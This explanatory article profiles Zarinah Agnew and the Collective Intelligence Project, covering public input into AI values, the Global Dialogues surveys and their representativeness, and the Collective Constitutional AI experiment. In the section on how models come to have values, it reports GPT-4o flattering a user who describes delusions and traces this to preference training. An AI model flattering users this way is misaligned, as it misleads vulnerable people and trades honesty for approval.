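# Zarinah Agnew on collective and democratic input into AI values

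## Zarinah Agnew and the case for public input into AI

Zarinah Agnew is a neuroscientist by training and research director of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that gathers people's views on artificial intelligence and tries to get companies and governments to use them. Agnew believes that a few companies currently decide how AI systems treat everyone who uses them, and that the public should share in those decisions. For this to work in practice, Agnew says, giving input has to become quick, cheap and useful to the people who build and test the models.

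### Career and the Collective Intelligence Project

Agnew worked in academic neuroscience for about 15 years, including postdoctoral research at University College London and the University of California, San Francisco. They published around 27 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Foresight Institute's short online profile, *Zarinah Agnew*. Some of the London work was on speech. In *Articulatory movements modulate auditory responses to speech* (2013), Agnew, McGettigan and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 volunteers and found that some hearing areas respond less to a voice while the listener is speaking or silently mouthing words.

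On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Agnew recalled realising that the things they cared about "were happening between brains, not within brains". They left their academic post for behavioural economics, which studies how people actually make choices, and became president of Irrational Labs. According to Irrational Labs' *our team* page, Kristen Berman founded the company in 2013 to help businesses and nonprofits use behavioural research.

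Agnew also runs three nonprofits, according to their entry in *Faculty*, published by Newspeak House, a London college of political technology where they lecture on collective behaviour. The Social Science Observatory studies social life outside the laboratory. Alternative Justices takes a prison-abolitionist approach to developing community-based ways to prevent and respond to harm. District Commons sets up experimental spaces where people can live differently. Many people in San Francisco knew Agnew mainly as an organiser. In *Zarinah Agnew*, a profile for the magazine The New Modality, Laurenson writes that Agnew was instrumental in Haight Street Commons, which connects the area's co-living houses, and describes their work on Sigil, a shared home where half the residents have been in prison.

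Agnew joined the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) in June 2024 to lead its partnerships and build up its research, according to CIP's *2024 Annual Report*. CIP's team page still lists them as research director.

Divya Siddarth left a job at Microsoft to found CIP in late 2022 with Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind. Most of CIP's projects gather or use collective input, meaning views collected from many people through a set procedure and combined into a result others can act on. In each round of its Global Dialogues, CIP asks about 1,000 people in some 70 countries questions about AI. With the AI company Anthropic, it ran Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in training a model on principles from the public. It also maintains Weval, a platform where communities write their own tests of AI models.

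CIP is funded by foundations and by technology companies' giving. Its funders in 2024 included the Ford Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Google.org, and it counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft Research among its partners. It therefore works with companies it also seeks to influence. Siddarth accepts this openly and said on the podcast that anything CIP does "has to practically work within that structure".

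### How AI models come to have values

Saying that an AI model has values is shorthand for saying that it has fairly steady tendencies, for instance in when it refuses a request, how it handles a political question, or whether it tells users that they are wrong. These tendencies come from training. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and developers then train it further to shape its answers. People disagree about whether anything like conviction lies behind the tendencies, but the tendencies affect users either way.

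Siddarth's example on the podcast was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became notorious for flattery. Siddarth said that if a user told it that voices in the walls were calling them a messiah, it would answer that they must be brilliant and ask to hear more. Siddarth traces part of the problem to a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many people compare two answers and pick the one they like better, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they picked. People tend to like answers that are nice to them, so enough of these choices make the model a flatterer, even if no one at the company decided that it should be one.

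Companies also set values deliberately, in writing. Some train a model on a constitution, a list of principles for its behaviour, and some publish a specification of how the model ought to act. Either way, whoever trains the model chooses the values by default, and that choice then applies wherever people use it. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) describes this in *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, with the phrase "private defaults become global rules".

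Siddarth distinguishes four things people can mean by democratic AI. One is access, so that people can use the technology in their own language. The others are a say in what developers build, a share in the economic benefits, and a part in governance. Agnew's argument is mostly about governance, specifically who shapes the behaviour of models that already exist or soon will.

### Polls, deliberations and binding votes

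The public can give input in several ways, including polls and deliberation. Poll respondents answer a question without preparation, perhaps in seconds, and the pollster counts the answers. In a deliberation, people consider reasons, trade-offs and one another's views before giving a judgement.

OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025) records a CIP event at which Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now a senior research fellow at CIP, described how people respond differently alone and in groups. Tang said that people asked individually about a divisive issue give extreme answers for or against having something in their backyard, but start to say "maybe", on conditions, when they discuss it in rooms of ten with an AI system helping to run the conversation. Taiwan has done this with about 450 people at once. Tang was recounting experience rather than presenting a controlled comparison,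 so the account is more useful as an illustration of deliberation's purpose than as proof that it works.

Unlike a poll or a deliberation, a binding vote requires whoever runs the system to do what the voters chose. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has come closest to this with its community models, which are AI models that a particular group adjusts for its own use. Agnew explained on the podcast that members propose values, such as that the model should never advise them to call the police, and everybody votes on the proposals. Those that pass a certain threshold of agreement go into a constitution that shapes the model. CIP has had a weaker arrangement with large developers. According to its *Global Dialogues* page, partners in its alignment assemblies, which are public input processes tied to a decision about AI, "committed to taking into account public voice". A company can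 keep that commitment to listen and still do the opposite of what people asked.

### Agnew's argument

Agnew makes parts of the case in a post on CIP's blog, on the podcast, and in an interview for a conference, World Summit AI's *Zarinah Agnew* (2025). Arranged in order, the premises are roughly as follows.

1. AI is changing people's lives faster than anyone can track the changes. (Factual.)
2. Very small groups of people, in a few places, steer the models. (Factual.)
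3. Users cannot put this right one by one, through their own choices. (Factual.)
4. Groups can work out things that their members could not work out alone. (Factual, though it holds only under some conditions.)
5. People should have a say over a technology that reshapes their lives. (Moral.)
6. So the public needs a standing way to give input, and it must be "fast, easy and more importantly, interface with AI model performance". (A practical conclusion, which needs the moral premise as well as the factual ones.)

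The first premise is probably true but hard to prove, because effects that nobody has tracked are hard to cite. In the blog post, Agnew cites results from Global Dialogues, including that many people already turn to chatbots for emotional support and trust the chatbots more than the companies that make them. These results show that AI has reached far into private life, but they don't measure how fast it got there. The second premise is hard to dispute for the leading commercial models. Agnew thinks the two together make the moment delicate, because people are growing close to systems that a few strangers control.

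The third premise addresses the objection that anyone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it. Agnew said on the podcast that users face "a giant carrot, an imperceptible stick, and no other choices". The conversation gets richer as users tell a chatbot more, but they can't see the downside of handing over private information. "No other choices" is too strong, since several companies offer rival chatbots. But switching between products that involve the same trade doesn't give users much say in the terms. Agnew adds that people who are good at prompting can already tailor a model to themselves, and expects the divide between them and everyone else to widen.

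Agnew's change of subject as a neuroscientist bears on premise four. If intelligence also lies between people, a thousand people who respond to one another may produce something that a thousand separate opinions, or a room of engineers, would not. Agnew relies heavily on this idea. In the World Summit AI interview, they described their nightmare as a society that AI has split into "siloed realms of 'truth'", with institutions too weak to deal with war or the climate crisis. Asked who or what could prevent it, Agnew replied, "Collective Intelligence". They called the Global Dialogues part of the infrastructure "to coordinate as a species". That goal is far more ambitious than surveying 1,000 people every two months, and one can accept the modest claim about groups without accepting that collective intelligence could prevent such a society.

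The moral premise gets the least attention. Agnew writes that the public is "left behind" in AI governance, which is a complaint only if the public should be involved. People could be owed a say because the technology affects them, however they use that say, or they could deserve one because their input makes the technology better. Agnew tends not to separate these reasons, and on the podcast described a "sweet spot" where people need to have input and where it leads to "genuinely better outcomes for everybody involved". Outside that spot, the two reasons can conflict. If public input made a model somewhat worse by most measures, someone who believes in the right to a say would still want it, while someone who cares only about results would drop it.

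Agnew thinks democracy has gained a reputation as slow, bureaucratic and hostile to innovation, and that input which costs too much or changes nothing ends in "democracy washing", where a company consults for show. Agnew therefore insists that people's answers feed into model performance. One way they have in mind is to use the answers as a benchmark for digital twins, AI models that stand in for people by predicting what they would say. But in the blog post Agnew calls an understanding of global views "necessary but insufficient", and on the podcast they asked for new legal and financial tools to move a technology into public ownership once it has become a public good.

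### Objections from expertise, majority error and delay

The opposing view is that developers and specialists should decide. This view is appealing when, for example, a company has to settle how its model should reply to a user who may be psychotic. The company has records of past conversations, can hire clinicians, and has engineers who know what else a change in training is likely to break. A thousand members of the public have none of these resources, and they wouldn't be sued if the model did harm.

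Siddarth regularly hears a blunter version, summed up on the podcast as "everyone's dumb and only technical experts should be doing this", without naming anyone who holds it. Siddarth conceded that you can't go around asking people how to evaluate GPT-4o for sycophancy and expect good decisions. But Siddarth said that people who get time and a space to take part have nuanced thoughts about what they want for themselves, their children and their communities, though there is also some hate speech and disruption. Agnew agreed, and added that many participants say nobody had ever asked them such questions.

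In this reply, specialists work out how to build and measure things, and the public has a say in the aims. In *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project argues that no expert-led definition of political bias could satisfy all sides in a polarised country, so an agreed definition has to come from people on those sides. That seems right for political bias, but it applies less well to the psychotic user, where the clinician knows something about the aim as well as the method. Agnew evidently sees this, since they also said they were waiting for psychological societies to write standard prompts for people who use a chatbot as a therapist. Neither Agnew nor the Collective Intelligence Project gives a rule for deciding which questions belong to specialists and which to the public, and whoever decides has a good deal of power. Thoughtful comments are also weak evidence of good decisions,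 because a person can speak movingly about the future of AI and still choose a bad policy for it.

Majorities can also be wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the arithmetic in 1785 for questions that have a right answer. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, and they judge independently, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84 per cent of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent of the time. If each voter's chance is 45 per cent, those percentages become the majority's chances of being wrong. Adding participants therefore helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. Deliberation may improve their chances by giving them facts and arguments, but it also means that they no longer judge independently, and one confident mistake can spread through the group. The outline of Agnew's lecture in Newspeak House's *The Science of Collectivity*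 covers both the conditions in which groups outperform individuals and those that produce "groupthink and social contagion". Only a test of a given exercise can show whether it meets the conditions for good group judgement.

Siddarth tells the story of the flattering chatbot to show why developers need deeper input from society, but a critic could use it as an example of developers following the preferences of a great many people and getting a worse model. Siddarth's answer is that the raters gave very shallow information, a quick choice between two replies, without considering what months of such replies would do to someone. That answer is fair, but it also means that the case for public input depends on the quality of the procedure, and that quick, low-effort procedures are the most worrying.

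Many questions about how a model should behave have no right answer in Condorcet's sense, and on those questions a majority may override a minority. CIP built one of its community models for people coming out of long prison terms, who did not want to rely on the police or the prison system. A worldwide majority might well reject such a model. CIP responds partly by letting such groups steer their own models, and partly by combining answers so that minority concerns stay visible beside the majority view. Siddarth would rather trust people's choices "for themselves and their communities", and admits that this means "swallowing a lot of downsides". This position is easiest to defend when the downsides fall on the people who made the choice, and harder to defend when everyone shares a general-purpose model or when one community's rules put outsiders at risk.

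Agnew mostly concedes the complaint that public input causes delay. They write that people hear "democratic inputs" and think of "arduous surveys and expensive focus groups", and that many associate public input with slowing progress down. Siddarth was just as frank in an interview with All Tech Is Human, a network for people who work on technology and society: "Humanity is not good at making wise collective decisions at speed and scale."

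The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has two replies. The first is that waiting is not neutral, because companies are already releasing agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* points out that decisions about how much freedom to give them "are de facto being made" in the meantime. The second is to cut the cost. CIP's 2024 report estimates that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1–2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million. CIP's online pilot asked 1,200 people in 68 countries forty questions, in eight languages, for between a tenth and a hundredth of the price.

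Those savings are large, but they come from cutting the days people would spend together in a room, the part of a deliberation most likely to change minds. How much of the benefit remains online is an open question. A faster survey gets the public's answer sooner, but it doesn't oblige any company to delay a release until the answer arrives.

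## What Global Dialogues finds and whose views it records

Most of Agnew's evidence about what the public thinks of AI comes from Global Dialogues. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, thank Agnew especially for developing the project, its questions and its partnerships. The Collective Intelligence Project had run nine rounds by August 2026. Its blog lists dialogues on mental health, sharing the wealth AI creates and the possibility of understanding other species.

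### One round from start to finish

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) repeats some questions to track change over time and invites AI companies, governments and civil society groups to submit their own. Before Round 9, which was about AI and democracy, CIP held an assembly of people who work in that field. CIP says they "helped inform the questions and overall narrative", so these experts had some influence over the narrative before any member of the public had answered.

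CIP finds its participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), published on Prolific's own website, explains the recruitment. Prolific divides the world into regions and gives each one places in proportion to its population, so if 8.5 per cent of the world lives in Southeast Asia, 8.5 per cent of the places go there. It also balances the sample by sex and country where it has plenty of members, but where it has few, anyone in the region can take a place, first come, first served. A region can therefore meet its quota with people from only a few of its countries.

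Participants then spend about 30 minutes on Remesh, an online discussion platform, in one of seven languages. They answer multiple-choice questions, write replies to open questions, and vote on other people's replies, which the platform translates. Remesh's *The world's first collective dialogue system* describes the same cycle of responding and evaluating.

Nobody can vote on a thousand replies in half an hour, so software estimates everyone's agreement with every reply from the few votes each person casts, as *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), a paper on the method, explains. If people who usually vote as you do liked a reply you never saw, the software predicts that you would like it too. Agreement with a written reply is therefore partly a prediction, whereas a multiple-choice result is an ordinary count.

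The same paper recommends bridging-based ranking, which favours replies that appeal to different groups. Suppose 90 per cent of younger people and 20 per cent of older people agree with one reply, while 60 per cent of younger people and 55 per cent of older people agree with another. In a mostly young sample, the first reply wins on total votes. The second wins if each reply's score is its support in the group that likes it least. CIP reported some Round 9 results this way. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group it measured agreed that humans should make the decisions because they are the ones affected.

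CIP publishes the data for anyone to download and also uses them to test digital twins. Banks says it takes one to two weeks to go from writing questions to preliminary results.

### What participants said

Agnew reports that 56.6 per cent of participants trust AI chatbots and 15.5 per cent distrust them, while 34.6 per cent trust the companies that make AI and 36.9 per cent distrust them. *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reports that the pattern held in three rounds of about 1,000 people each. But CIP asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests and whether companies do what is right, so the different wording may explain part of the 22-point gap in trust. Faith and community leaders are a fairer comparison, because CIP used the "best interests" wording for them too, and 44.2 per cent of participants trusted them.

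Agnew writes that nearly half of respondents turn to AI for emotional support at least weekly. The Collective Intelligence Project's January 2026 index report, *How the World Lives with AI*, draws on seven rounds and more than 6,000 people. It puts daily use at 15 per cent, weekly use at 43 per cent and use at least monthly at 67 per cent. The weekly figure appears to include daily users, since Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports nearly 15 per cent daily and another 28 per cent weekly in Round 4.

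Agnew's most striking figure is that 36.3 per cent of 1,023 people had experienced a moment when an AI seemed conscious or understanding. The wording in the index report is that they felt an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". This combines two very different experiences, so someone who thought a chatbot had read their mood well would be counted. Some of the examples participants gave are modest, such as "The AI was able to give the feedback I expected", which 45 people agreed with. The answers don't support CIP's claim in the index report that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious.

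The index report also bears on the worry that chatbots flatter their users. After talking to AI, 44.5 per cent of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs, and 4.8 per cent felt less certain. Greater certainty isn't necessarily a problem, since a chatbot might have given someone good evidence for a true belief, but we would expect this imbalance if chatbots tend to agree with their users. People were more protective of children than of themselves. Although 87.4 per cent feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, parents were more likely than non-parents to use AI companions themselves (54.5 per cent compared with 42.2 per cent).

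In Round 9, 1,103 people in 69 countries took part. When the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides for them, and 8.4 per cent chose a human who does so. CIP describes this as a preference for "democratic empowerment" over "democratic surrender". These terms strongly suggest that CIP hoped people would prefer to decide for themselves.

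In the same round, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. This is consistent with the 3.7 per cent, because people can have a low opinion of their representatives without wanting a machine to take over. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. Of 1,033 people, 77.2 per cent said they would be more likely to join in a community decision if an AI sent them a report on how the decision would affect their household. This finding is more doubtful, because it is easy to say so in a survey and many of them might not take part.

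### Where the 58 per cent came from

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) states in its review of 2025 that 58 per cent of participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. This conflicts with nearly everything else CIP has published on the question. Agnew's post and the index report both give 37 per cent. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that the figure was 38 per cent in Round 6 and that the result had held steady in every round.

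The 58 per cent that the review gives for the question about whether AI could make better decisions almost certainly belongs to a question about trust. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that in Round 4, which had 1,052 participants, 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. Separately, 38 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions.

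A smaller problem is that the index report gives the same number, 58 per cent, as the share of people who trust chatbots more than elected representatives. If this is the Round 4 result, it doesn't show that, because some of the 58 per cent may trust their representatives just as much, and some of the others may distrust both but distrust politicians more. CIP would have to compare each person's two answers to find the actual share.

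CIP's participant count is also inconsistent. According to the review, more than 10,000 people took part in six dialogues during 2025, but the seven rounds that Hadfield and Konya list total about 7,500.

### How closely the sample matches the world

The review calls Global Dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. Hadfield, who works at CIP, and Konya devised the Global Representativeness Index to measure this sort of claim. They divide the world's population into groups, for example by country, gender and age together. For each group *i*, they take its share of the sample, *pᵢ*, and its share of the population, *qᵢ*, and calculate:

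GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

The score is 1 minus half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population. The sum is halved because a shortfall in one group always means an excess in another, so each difference is counted twice. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the sample and the population have no groups in common. If 40 per cent of a population is under 35 but 67 per cent of the sample is, each of the two age groups is off by 27 points, so half the sum is 0.27 and the score is 0.73.

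A sample can score well on one characteristic and badly on several at once. The Collective Intelligence Project publishes these averages for rounds up to Round 8:

| Groups compared | Average score | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | about 1,080 |
| Continent | 0.83 | 965 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 241 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 | 102 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 189 |

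The effective sample is the number of randomly chosen people who would give results as precise as the survey's after researchers correct for imbalances in who took part. The correction gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, which also magnifies the quirks of the few people sampled from them. If 45 per cent of a population is rural but only 10 per cent of a sample of 1,000 is, each rural answer has to count 4.5 times, and the results are about as precise as those from 420 randomly chosen people. No correction can supply the views of a group with nobody in the sample.

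The score of 0.34 is less bad than it looks, because even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 people could score only 0.79 when there are 2,699 groups to fill. Global Dialogues therefore reached about 43 per cent of the possible maximum. Still, Hadfield and Konya themselves class anything below 0.4 as "poor", and the score fell to 0.296 in Round 8, which had 904 people.

CIP can reasonably claim that Global Dialogues covers unusually many countries for a survey of its size, but "most representative" is too strong, because that depends on the measure. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic study, averages only 0.20 for country, gender and age, largely because it covers fewer countries. But it has around 58,000 respondents per wave, and its effective sample on that measure is 5,695. It also matches the world's population better than Global Dialogues does on age alone (0.83 to 0.71)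 and on the split between town and country (0.85 to 0.63). UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), a United Nations survey, ran in 36 languages, against seven for Global Dialogues, and covered 21 countries that hold 63 per cent of the world's people.

### What 1,103 people can tell us

If Round 9 had been a simple random sample of the world, a result near 50 per cent from its 1,103 participants would have had a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of people). But the participants came from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, and the margin for a country with 16 participants is about 25 points. If eight of those 16 agreed with something, the true share in that country could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. For worldwide results, the typical effective sample of 189 gives a margin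 of about 7 points.

These calculations cover only random sampling error. Pew Research Center (2025), in notes on its own international polling, warns that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce further error. Global Dialogues has a bigger problem because its participants volunteered for paid online studies and were not randomly selected. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says that Round 9 participants needed reliable internet access, that 67 per cent were under 35, and that the group was mostly urban and digitally engaged. This fits poorly with CIP's claim in the index report to question "a representative sample of the globe", and with its description of an earlier round, in a reply to a reader, as "a stratified representative sample".

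The part of this bias that comes from age is easy to estimate. In Round 6, 53 per cent of people aged 18 to 35 used AI daily, against 42 per cent of older people. Two-thirds of the sample were in the younger group, which makes the overall figure about 49 per cent. If the younger group were 40 per cent of the sample, the figure would be about 46 per cent, a difference of about three points that doesn't overturn the result.

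Leaving out people who are offline could matter more. Suppose a quarter of the world's adults have no internet access and never use a chatbot. Even if Global Dialogues described everyone else perfectly, the share who use AI for emotional support at least monthly would fall from two-thirds to half once all adults were counted. People who sign up for paid online tasks may also be keener on AI than other internet users, and weighting by age or country wouldn't remove that difference.

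National surveys give some idea of opinion outside this group. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and finds more people concerned than excited about the technology's growing use. Banks reports that 71 per cent of Global Dialogues participants feel AI has already made their lives better. These results don't contradict each other, because the questions differ and people can be grateful for a tool while worrying about its future effects. But the Global Dialogues result alone gives a more favourable picture of public opinion than the two together.

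### Who is the public?

Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a more basic problem in *Who is the public?* (31 August 2026), a report on a workshop about public feedback on AI. Dai separates several groups that people might mean by "the public", including a product's users, the people who take part in studies, and anyone who wants to report a problem. The choice of group affects which concerns get heard. For instance, a job applicant whom an employer rejected using an AI tool may never have used a chatbot, so a survey of chatbot users could miss their concerns.

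Dai supports public feedback but doubts how much paid studies reveal. Dai notes that a typical academic study on Prolific pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states but a significant sum in some other countries. People at the workshop were unsure how this affects who signs up. Dai advises reading no more than one significant figure into a poll and using polls for coarse judgements of the public mood. The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in AI companies is large enough to meet that standard. The Collective Intelligence Project also remarked that slightly more people each round thought AI could decide better, but that increase is too small to meet it, and Round 9's 36.6 per cent gives no sign of a continuing rise.

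CIP had already answered this kind of criticism six days earlier, when it described Round 9 as "a structured global dialogue — not a nationally representative opinion poll". It said it was looking for regional patterns and opinions, not precision about any one country. This is a good answer to the problem of having 16 people per country, and a good defence of the written replies, since an argument from a young city-dweller in Nairobi may be worth hearing whether or not that person is typical. It is a weaker defence of the percentages, and CIP's headlines are mostly percentages about "people" or "the global public".

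As an alternative, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting individuals' reports about AI systems already in use and combining them to find patterns. This could reveal harms that no survey designer had thought to ask about. But people with the time, confidence and anger to file a report are not a cross-section of society either. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, a paper on automated deliberation, says more generally that self-selected voices are likely to be unrepresentative.

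### Has anyone changed their mind?

CIP says that Global Dialogues produce "considered judgments after exposure to tradeoffs, disagreement, and collective reasoning". The Deliberative Poll is an established way to test for such judgments. Researchers survey a sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, the poll aims to show what the whole public would think under good conditions.

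Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberation with Meta in October 2024 on how AI agents should behave. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that about 900 people took part, from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They read about the costs and benefits of 19 policy proposals, discussed them in small groups, and put questions to experts. About 1,000 others answered the same surveys before and after without deliberating, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussion from that of other events in those weeks. Participants became less likely to agree that AI would make people feel less lonely, and more likely to agree that agents help people become creative. They also understood some facts about AI better, although the technical ones remained hard.

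Each Global Dialogues percentage comes from asking people once, with no comparison group. Participants do see other people's reasons, which is more than most polls offer, and their votes show which reasons they find persuasive. But someone can vote for a reason because it matches what they already thought. Participants also have many questions to get through in half an hour, which leaves little time to read, object or reconsider. Global Dialogues therefore shows that people encountered other views, but not whether they weighed them. CIP could test this fairly cheaply by asking one question before and after the voting, and having a random half of the participants skip the exchange in between.

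Deliberation matters more for some questions than others. People can say how often they use a chatbot for comfort without deliberating, so a good poll with a better sample would be enough. But most people have never had to think about whether AI should help run a community, and their first answer may change.

Global Dialogues and Stanford's forum found similar views on AI agents. About eight in ten Round 6 participants wanted AI to ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if that made it slower. Participants in Stanford's forum, who had spent much longer on the subject, also wanted control over their agents and were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own without being open about it. This agreement makes it less likely that the preference is due to who belongs to Prolific or to hasty first reactions. The forum does not corroborate Agnew's figures on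 trust, because its proposals were about how agents should behave.

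## Alignment assemblies, Collective Constitutional AI and the power to act on public input

Agnew wants public input to change how AI models behave. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) attempted this in two experiments in 2023, before Agnew joined. Its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, led an assembly on AI risks with OpenAI and Collective Constitutional AI with Anthropic. Agnew isn't an author of the paper on the Anthropic experiment. They are more closely connected with Community Models, a later project that they have explained in public.

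### The OpenAI risk assembly

In *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a recorded OpenAI talk, Siddarth said the organisers of an alignment assembly must know which decision they want to affect, whom to involve, what to ask and which tools to use. For the OpenAI assembly, CIP chose to ask about risks that developers could test for, because a developer has to understand a model before deciding much else about it. Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had wondered whether this was the right question, but came to like it partly because it was "actionable and important for AI companies".

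*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a two-week exercise in June 2023 with 1,000 Americans, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region. They completed a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public", using AllOurIdeas, a website that shows people two statements at a time and asks which they prefer. The site scores each statement based on its wins and losses in these comparisons. CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants added the other 44, including the five that scored highest.

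The top-ranked statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand what these systems are and how they work, because "Over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. A proposal to get rid of regulations and let the technology "run wild" came last. When CIP grouped the statements, those about oversight, understanding and governance ranked above those about any specific danger. Misuse ranked highest among the dangers.

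CIP had planned to find out which tests people wanted, but many asked for better governance instead. Moderators removed statements they thought nobody could act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". The results therefore show that people preferred regulated AI to unregulated AI, but not how many would have preferred no AI.

Six participants then met OpenAI staff. One, who used ChatGPT daily, feared that people would lose the ability to think critically, just as GPS has led them to stop memorising routes. CIP recommended that companies monitor the effects of released models, test for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use AI, explain the technology better and create lasting forums for public input.

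OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and reply. In its printed response, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, pointed to its existing grants and safety work, and said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. It gave no dates and didn't address the recommendations one by one. Ahmad had warned in the July talk that feeding public input straight into training could have unintended consequences for many users, which is a fair reason for caution. Ahmad had also suggested that OpenAI could explain publicly why it did or didn't act on something, but the response contains little such explanation.

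### How Collective Constitutional AI worked

Anthropic went further and trained a model on what the public said. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

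Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. To choose statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus, which does the same job as the bridging-based ranking in Global Dialogues:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree with *s* | group A) × P(agree with *s* | group B)

A statement's score is the estimated chance that a random member of group A agrees with it, multiplied by the same chance for group B. A statement that 95 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B agree with scores 0.38, while one that 80 per cent of each group agrees with scores 0.64. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent agreement in each.

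Choosing statements this way leaves out the ones that divide the public. Those were fairly rare here. For half of the statements, the shares of people agreeing and disagreeing differed by at least 75 percentage points. But a developer probably needs the least help with statements that nearly everyone accepts.

The researchers reworded the chosen statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic then trained two models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles and learns to produce the ones that fit better. One model used the public constitution, and the other used the "standard" constitution that Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The training was otherwise the same.

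Huang and colleagues openly describe the judgements they made along the way:

| Decision | What the researchers chose | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the public | US adults who had some familiarity with generative AI | People in other countries, or those most affected |
| How to start the voting | 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution | No examples, which had confused people in pilots |
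| What to remove | Among others, requests that a constitution could not carry out | Pass these requests to Anthropic separately |
| How to use the votes | Keep the statements with the highest group-aware consensus | Keep them all and give popular ones more weight in training |
| Where to stop | At 95 distinct ideas, to match Anthropic's constitution | Set a minimum level of support |
| How to handle repetition | Merge similar statements | Let repeated ideas count more |

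Some of these choices would be harder to defend now. Moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with email access could report such activity, and developers might want public input on whether it should.

### What changed in the model

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's more often listed behaviour to avoid.

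The public constitution did not make the model less capable. With it, the model scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, against 72.4 per cent for the standard model, and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, against 85.2 per cent. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They scored the standard model 22 points higher for harmlessness, which means they would prefer it only about 53 per cent of the time.

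The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions that the researchers tested, including age, race and religion, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. A constitution that stresses impartiality may help a model avoid this. The result is encouraging, but the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they don't know how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

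The public model's answers were also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Americans had asked for an impartial chatbot, but becoming more impartial made it less representative of them. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so the evidence that the public got what it asked for is indirect.

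### Public input in today's constitutions

Anthropic has used little of Collective Constitutional AI in its products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing the company's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that Anthropic used one clause from the public constitution to train a model it released.

Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who works on citizens' assemblies, says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts, but not from the public. Something from the 2023 exercise may survive in the new text. Anthropic does consult its users on other matters. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of them, in 159 countries, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it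 for.

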